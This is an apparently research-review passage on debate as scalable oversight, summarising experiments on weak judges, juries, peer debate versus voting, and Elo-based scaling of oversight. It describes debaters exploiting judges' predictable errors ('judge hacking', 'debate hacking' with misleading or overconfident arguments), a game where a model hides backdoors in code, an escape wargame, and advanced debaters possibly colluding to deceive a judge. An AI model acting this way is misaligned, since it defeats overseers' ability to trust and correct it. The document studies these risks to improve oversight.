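All of these results rely on the judge getting the final check right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm, since the procedure can repeat the question or put it to someone else. Predictable mistakes are more serious because debaters can learn to exploit them.

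Suppose the judge in the worked example always forgets to carry when multiplying, and so works out 29 × 3 as 67. A proposer trained against this judge could claim 67 at step 12. The opponent would rightly dispute that step, but this would direct the judge to a calculation it gets wrong. The judge would accept 67, and the false answer would win.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about people's cognitive blind spots in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), and proposes as a partial remedy that a jury of several people judge each debate. In June 2026 Voudouris, Witte and Akata followed this with a paper on judge hacking, in which a model learns in training to win the judge's approval without being right.

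A jury helps only if its members don't share a bias. If nine jurors each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if an argument exploits a bias they share, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right just 27% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

Model judges have the same limitation. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance that errors cause in a vote among K judges. It multiplies the variance for a single judge by (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K, where ρ is now the correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges removes only half the variance. The best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

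There is some evidence that rhetoric sways human judges even when an opponent takes part. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read model-written debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The trick moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

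The design probably exaggerates the danger in one respect. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick, so the opponent could not point it out. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it than those who did not (48% against 63%), so an opponent that exposed the trick might have undone some of its effect. On the other hand, the models used these tricks because the researchers told them to, and models trained to win could find better ones.

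Irving and colleagues had already suggested majority votes, training for judges, and setting aside the kinds of question that people judge badly. Irving's 2025 *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats human answers as one input to a larger procedure, which also determines how to train the judges, when to consult them and whether to use counterarguments. The whole procedure has to be safe even where people are systematically wrong. This is the right goal, but the designer still needs some idea of where people go wrong.

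### The formats that experiments use

Experiments rarely follow the 2018 rules exactly. The main difference between the formats is how much argument the judge gets to see:

| Format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Direct question-answering | The question, with no help |
| Consultancy | One model's case for an answer, and its replies to the judge's questions |
| Answer plus critic | One model's answer and another model's criticism of it |
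| Answer, critic and rebuttal | The same, followed by the first model's reply |
| Debate with assigned sides | Arguments for two different answers, chosen by the experimenter |
| Debate with chosen sides | Arguments for whatever answers the two models prefer |

Under the 2018 rules, both models choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters often assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one instead, to test directly whether the truth has an advantage. This also guarantees that one answer is right. Models that choose for themselves can both be wrong, and Elasky and Nakasako found that judges then tend to endorse a plausible argument anyway.

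*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training with feedback from AI judges, calls its two models Alice and Bob and names its formats A, AB and ABA after the order in which they speak. In the A format, the judge sees only Alice's answer and decides whether it is correct. AB adds a critique from Bob, and ABA also adds Alice's rebuttal, so both resemble code review. The rebuttal may matter less than the critique, since *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

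When the models take turns, the order may favour one of them. Liu and Rashkovan's participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in the same two, so the gap may have arisen because those two were easier. Irving and colleagues suggest having both models write each statement at the same time, or holding the debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. The judge may also decide when the debate ends. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), many judges ended it too early, as in the vacation example.

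The same study introduced consultancy as a baseline, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later compared debate with both consultancy and direct question-answering. The consultant typically has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, this shows that an opponent protects them from an adviser that is often wrong by design, but not that debate is better than an ordinary assistant trying to give the right answer. Direct question-answering is a tougher comparison in one way, because a judge who hears no argument can't be misled by one.

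### What a check has to guarantee

Outside experiments, a person who asks a model for advice is usually in something like a consultancy, with no opponent to find flaws in the advice. Zhang and colleagues say the person can rely on checks in this situation only if each check has a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. That limit must hold whatever the model says and however the conversation has gone so far.

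In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J, and the model can't change the result by arguing.

That meets the condition, but the limit can be weak. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, one random check finds the conflict 1% of the time, and the organiser would need to check 95 different requirements for a 95% chance of finding it. An opponent that knows where the conflict is can reduce this to one check. Some tasks allow much stronger random checks. Freivalds' check, a standard test for large matrix multiplications, passes a wrong result at most half the time, so a wrong result passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026)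 develops single-model protocols for a broader range of tasks, including some that depend on human judgments.

Models used as checkers rarely come with a limit of this kind. The detection rates in earlier sections are averages over particular sets of outputs, which can hide a type of error that the checker always misses. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a model as a checker only if it meets the same condition. A model judge in a debate would also have to meet it before its verdicts could carry a guarantee, and a high benchmark score doesn't establish that it does.

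## What debate adds for a weaker judge

The theorems about debate assume players far better than any real model, so only experiments can show whether debate helps a judge in practice. The experiments below used models that had not been trained to debate. Researchers gave them the rules in a prompt, let them argue, and counted how often a weaker judge reached the right answer.

### Judges who could not see the evidence

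*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success with debate, using questions about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate, in which each side argued for one answer over three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

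| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

Guessing would score 50%. The last figure for people is an estimate from an earlier study that used the same collection of questions.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive consultant made it less accurate, presumably because nobody answered the consultant when it argued for the wrong side. When people still chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater on the right side had picked weak quotations.

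### Why hidden evidence makes the difference

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this result holds more widely. The study used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying strength each served as judge.

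Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but it didn't always beat having the judge answer the question alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, most of debate's advantage disappeared. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

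Debate can help a weak judge a lot when the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't. Suppose a question asks why a pilot in a story turned back, and one debater quotes the line in which the fuel gauge reads empty. The judge, who was close to guessing before, learns a decisive fact and needs little skill to use it. If the judge already has the story, the quotation adds nothing, and the debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. A judge too weak to follow the debaters' reasoning may then be misled as easily as helped.

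The judge also needs the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. Real oversight often falls between cases where the judge cannot see the evidence and cases where the judge has read all of it. A maintainer may have an agent's whole transcript but no time to read its 35,000 lines, so a critic that points to the right line would supply evidence the maintainer would probably miss.

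Kenton and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak results. Developers train models to answer questions, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates.

The paper's most encouraging result for debate came from cases where a model argued for the answer it believed. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, though a little worse at accepting a right one. That may well be a good tradeoff for someone who wants to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

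### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark where a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests determined whether each program was right, and a hidden grid determined whether each puzzle answer was.

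A strong model, the proposer, first writes an answer. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer and states whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer also defends its own answer, but there is no critic. No model has to argue against its own view, which makes this consultancy a fairer baseline than the usual kind.

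The table shows how often each model solves the problems alone and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers) compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
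| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this estimate more reliable. By that estimate, three pairs gained between 7 and 16 points. The other two showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed one of up to about three to five points.

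Most of the gain came from catching more wrong answers. Based on the published error counts, the Qwen3.5-35B judge detected about 39% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 67% after a debate. On the puzzles, the detection rate rose from about 51% to 78% with Gemini and from 30% to 53% with Opus. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout. The gpt-oss judge caught about 58% of wrong programs with or without a critic, so it started well above the Qwen judge's 39%.

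### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is from the answer alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just repeating or dismissing them.

In the first pair, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when it judged the programs alone and 0.85 once it had the critic's first message. In all three successful pairs, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score. In the other two, the judge had little or nothing to gain, because the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than a point.

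A simpler measure, the generator-verifier gap, doesn't distinguish the pairs where criticism helped from those where it didn't, because all the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them.

To find out what the judges did with the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of their verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an example. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that involved such a check.

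| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the last two rows, the judge checked much less after a critic had spoken. No person has confirmed Opus's readings. Each figure could be off by 10 to 13 points, but the fall from 67% to 16% is far larger than that.

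Two of the programming problems show the difference. In one, the program had to produce a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For three nodes the smallest possible total is five, but the program's first check let through totals of three and four. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a case that neither debater had tried, got the wrong result and rejected the program.

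In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input but was wrong about what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge approved the program with 99% confidence, in the mistaken belief that it had a special rule for zero. Running the program on that input would have revealed the error, but the judges couldn't run code.

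Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions held together or failed together in every pair, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. The type of task may also matter, since both puzzle pairs gained but only one of the three code pairs did.

A follow-up on the first pair gives better evidence for the role of the critic's lead, because it keeps the debates the same and changes only the judge:

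| Judge | Judge's prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 |

The last gain could be chance. The score after a debate barely changes across the four rows, while the score without a critic rises as the judge improves. Part of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse on its own. That prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, and the judge sometimes invented bugs as a result. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

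A team can label a small sample of its own tasks and compare the critic with the judge on them before paying for any debates. If the critic does no better than the judge, adding it is unlikely to help.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for situations in which one side may want to deceive the judge, but the experiment doesn't test this. Its prompts for the programming problems describe a collaborative review. Both models win if the program is correct and the critic agrees, and the critic loses if it rejects a correct program. A team with such a critic could use the critic's verdict directly and get about the same accuracy without a judge. A weaker judge is worth having when the team trusts the judge more than it trusts the critic, and these results don't show how well the judge would resist a critic that tried to mislead it.

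### One critique gives nearly all the gain

On the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict from the answer and the critic's first message alone as it did from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant loss when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

Rebuttals should help when the critic is wrong. In one case, the critic traced a correct program, forgot a step that updates a counter, and reported a bug. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. False objections like this were uncommon, affecting 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programs. Critics more often approved a wrong answer, and if the proposer and critic share a mistake, further debate is unlikely to expose it.

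For Qwen3-4B, rebuttals moved 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but the total number of errors barely changed.

Leaving out the rebuttals saves money. With a stored answer to start from, one critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents per programming problem for the first Qwen pair, compared with 6 cents for a full debate. For the Opus pair on the puzzles, the critique and verdict cost $0.76, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of a critic. When a second consultant replaced the critic, one of the two Qwen judges showed no clear improvement and the other got worse.

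Faulty answer keys can hide any benefit from debate. In an earlier experiment on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, the judge approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark, because a review done largely by models found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series from 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten days, and when the judge approved them, this was counted as an error.

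### People who begin with a wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to answer questions before and after a debate. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Each offered a true and a false statement, for example that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research into them and gave up. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements they were assigned, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

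The study includes 507 people across five experiments, but the main comparison rests on 172 of them:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

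The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). But the final score was only 57.6%, which isn't clearly better than guessing because the margin of error with 92 people is about ten points either way. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

After a debate, 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer switched, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. The debate therefore did more than make people doubt their first answer, which would have led both groups to switch about equally often. With a consultant, the rates were 41% and 44%, so the switching did not favor the correct answer, and people became more confident as they changed their minds.

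Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question would help people answer another question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could be due to chance. Confidence after a debate was a moderately useful signal of whether an answer was right. In a larger pool that included people from the group discussions, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues' trained judges, who had verified quotations to rely on, were right 94% of the time when their confidence met the same threshold.

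### Model judges on the same questions

The results for models are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate, which could be chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy, which probably isn't.

Three small open models did worse as judges after a debate, though the drop was clear only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments explains much of this. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge that favors the first argument this strongly isn't weighing the two sides. A team could easily detect this by showing the judge each debate in both orders.

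Most of the larger models had already learned the facts, so a debate could give them little new information. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. In this setup, debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. But among GPT-5.2 judges instructed to hold a wrong belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective for strong enough reasons, so these results may partly measure how a model balances two conflicting instructions.

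### What panels of judges did

Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries to protect against mistakes that debaters could learn to exploit. Carro and colleagues later tried several kinds of jury, but only with debaters that argued fixed positions.

The researchers put human participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest of any arrangement for people.

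The vote itself adds less than these figures suggest. In the experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right on their own after the debate. If three people each have a 59% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right with probability

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 = 63%,

which is almost exactly what happened. Most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting contributed the few extra points that the formula predicts.

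Discussion didn't make people more accurate. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When two models took the place of the other people, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Voting did not clearly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and requiring consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to conform to the majority. When three of them discussed a case without having to agree, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When they had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. A judge that alone had the right answer changed it somewhat more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer, but that difference could be chance.

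Discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed panel, seven judges drawn from five models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of a panel of seven copies of Claude. The prompts for the mixed panel also gave the judges different invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't clearly help in any arrangement. The researchers had planted the same belief, right or wrong, in most members of each panel, so when the belief was wrong, most judges on the larger panel still started with the same mistake.

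### Whether the two studies conflict

Elasky and colleagues found large gains for three model judges, while Carro and colleagues found gains for few of theirs. The judges had different tasks in the two studies, so both results can be right.

In the code and puzzle experiments, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was evidence that something was wrong. In the science questions, the researchers assigned an advocate to each of the two statements, so the judge could learn nothing from the presence of an objection and had to rely entirely on the quality of the arguments.

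A judge can also trace a program or compare grids, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether Congress or a regulator banned something in the 1970s. It must either already know or trust a debater, and these debaters had no tool to verify their evidence. This makes it hard for a judge to check claims in the way Elasky and colleagues consider necessary. Their other condition is impossible to assess here, because Carro and colleagues did not measure how often Opus 4.5 itself could tell the true statements from the false ones.

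Debate may have helped people on these questions because they knew so little about them. A participant who had never heard of Concorde was in much the same position as a judge who hadn't read the story, and the debate supplied facts that the models already had. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation and add that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately ahead of the judge.

This explanation is after the fact, since no experiment has tested the same judges on both kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues also used no human judges, so their results don't show whether a single critique would help a maintainer as much as it helped Gemini 3 Flash.

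### How oversight changes as the gap widens

These experiments compare a few pairs of models at fixed distances. Engels instead estimates how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer, called the Guard, plays against a model called Houdini that tries to escape its oversight. If their ratings in a particular game are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

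1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 behind, and 1% when it is 800 behind.

Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles, based on its results against other models. The analysis relates these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. The assumed relationship is flat for models too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

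There were four games:

- In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify it through discussion and votes.
- In debate, the Guard is the judge, and the debaters play the part of Houdini.
- In the backdoor game, Houdini hides a malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In the wargame, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

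Debate had the most favourable pattern for oversight. On questions designed to test truthfulness, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. Stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

Engels also considers oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 300-point advantage in some game when both sides have equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. If the model to be checked is 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 64% of the time, so both succeed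 41% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 33%.

With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates for a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargame. All four rates fall further as the model under oversight gets stronger.

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. As in Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. A Guard that guessed which lines of a program hid a backdoor would succeed far less often. The result also depends on the two debaters opposing each other, and Engels notes that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

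## Debate among several models, and debate about what an agent did

In a judged debate, a judge who takes no part in the argument decides who is right. Many products and teams of agents instead use peer debate, in which the models that argue also decide the result. This section compares peer debate with a plain vote, then discusses debates about what an agent did during a run.

### How peer debate works

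The procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Du and colleagues. Suppose three copies of a model have to decide whether the astropy fix handles an empty table:

1. Each copy answers alone and gives its reasons. Two say yes. The third says no, because the code reads the first row before checking that there is one.
2. Each copy receives the other two answers, with an instruction to treat them as advice and give an updated answer.
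3. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, a program counts the answers and the majority wins. (Some versions have another model write a summary.)

Ideally, the first two copies find the problem with the first row and change their answers. But the third copy may instead change its correct answer because it is outnumbered.

Du and colleagues reported that debate gave large gains over a single answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. But three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so a single answer is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, which takes the most common of nine independent answers from one model.

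### Debate against a plain vote

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open models. The table shows average accuracy:

| Questions | One answer | Debate, three copies for three rounds | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
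| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer wherever there was room to improve, but it never clearly beat the vote and clearly lost to it on the common-sense questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy rereads the others' answers in every round.

During the discussion, models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and did the reverse in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, much as a single critique gave most of the benefit in judged debates. Simply voting on the same number of answers worked at least as well.

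Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among nine answers from the same models. With debate, some weak teams beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting produced gains of that size more often. For several small models, voting is therefore probably a better choice than debate.

The study tested small models on short questions, so the result may not hold for stronger models or longer tasks. It also found a technical fault that could distort other comparisons. Some debates grew so long that they filled the models' context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, fixing this reduced debate's deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06.

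Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had already found that voting accounts for most of the gain from peer debate. They compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers, which takes less compute than any debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. The gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%; on the other six benchmarks, their averages were about the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote led by about two points even when arithmetic was excluded.

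Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model. Each copy holds points for each possible answer and picks an answer in proportion to its points. A copy with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. It then reads the group's five answers and adds one point for each. If three of the five are right, it has 9 points out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 60%. If all five are right, its chance of being right rises to 73% (11 out of 15), and if only one is right, it falls to 47% (7 out of 15). But if its peers are also right 60% of the time, the average over all possible outcomes is exactly 60%.

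A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Under this model, discussion can bring the copies into agreement but doesn't make them more accurate on average. Voting does help, because if five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The proof depends on treating answers as votes, so each copy adds a point for an answer whether the argument behind it is good or bad. That assumption prevents better arguments from winning more often, which is what debate is supposed to achieve. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which models infer an underlying concept from each other's responses and debate beats the first vote under certain conditions. The disagreement is largely about how well real models can recognise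 a better argument.

Some experiments favour debate slightly. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer product attributes that were only implied. Two copies debating for five rounds reached 87.9%, while a majority vote reached 86.7%. Both methods used ten model calls, but the debate probably used more tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

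### How agreement spreads a wrong answer

When models in a debate converge on one answer, some of the changes come from attempting the question a second time, rather than from checking each other's work or being persuaded by it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions where their first answers differed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the copies changed 37% of their answers.

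When the copy saw its peers' answers but not their reasons, it changed 29% of the answers that had survived this test to match a peer's. Of these 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

The number of peers with the right answer mattered a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers chose the answers of four peers themselves:

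| Peers with the right answer | Accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer was rarely enough to change the outcome. Discussion therefore tends to help on questions where the group is already mostly right, and a vote would usually get those right without it. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was correct 77.35% of the time, whether the copies had read each other's reasoning or only reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong group answers, turned 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

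A weak member can also lower a team's accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Two Llama copies and one Mistral got 58.2% of common-sense questions right by voting on their first answers, but 50.2% after a debate. Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, although many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. A team with one of each model improved after debate on two of the three benchmarks.

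In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied debate in teams of ten identical small models. Models conformed heavily even when they saw only two peers, and in the worst case they adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The share of problems that at least one model had solved exceeded the team's final accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. Debate isn't responsible for all of that gap, because a plain vote also discards correct minority answers. But debate was no more accurate than having each model reconsider alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

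One likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever it has just read. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models that more often gave up correct answers also showed more superficial agreement, with a correlation of 0.90. Sycophancy had less effect with three debaters than with two.

Agreement at the end of a peer debate is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The copies of the model may have shared a mistake from the start, and after the first round their answers are no longer independent. A harness should keep the first answers, because early disagreement is a useful reason to send the case to a better checker.

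### Competing or cooperating to find errors

Peer debaters usually work together to find the right answer, while debaters before a judge usually compete. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on checking answers written by GPT-4 or Llama 2. Two models examined each answer, and a judge decided whether it contained an error.

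In the competitive version, the debaters argued for opposite verdicts, so one always had to defend the wrong verdict. Some debaters misled the judge, which the researchers call debate hacking. One misread the requirements of a mathematics problem and said that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary". Others used overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed" or moved the argument to side issues.

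The cooperative version, ColMAD, tells the debaters to look for the truth together and add what the other has missed. They must quote their evidence, and a program checks that the quotes match exactly. They must also name a possible weakness in their own claims and state their confidence.

The table shows results on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and one of the debaters, and Llama 3.1 70B was the other debater. Each cell gives the detection rate and then precision, both calculated from the published scores.

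| Task that GPT-4 had done | GPT-4o-mini alone | Competing debaters | Cooperating debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a mathematics problem | 98%, 66% | 66%, 68% | 100%, 64% |
| Check claims against evidence | 88%, 66% | 61%, 72% | 94%, 63% |
| Decide if a question is answerable | 78%, 64% | 39%, 71% | 90%, 65% |

The judge missed many more errors when the debaters competed, and flagged more answers when they cooperated. The gain on the last task looks real, since the detection rate rose without loss of precision. The 100% detection rate on mathematics problems is less impressive, because more than a third of ColMAD's flags on them were wrong.

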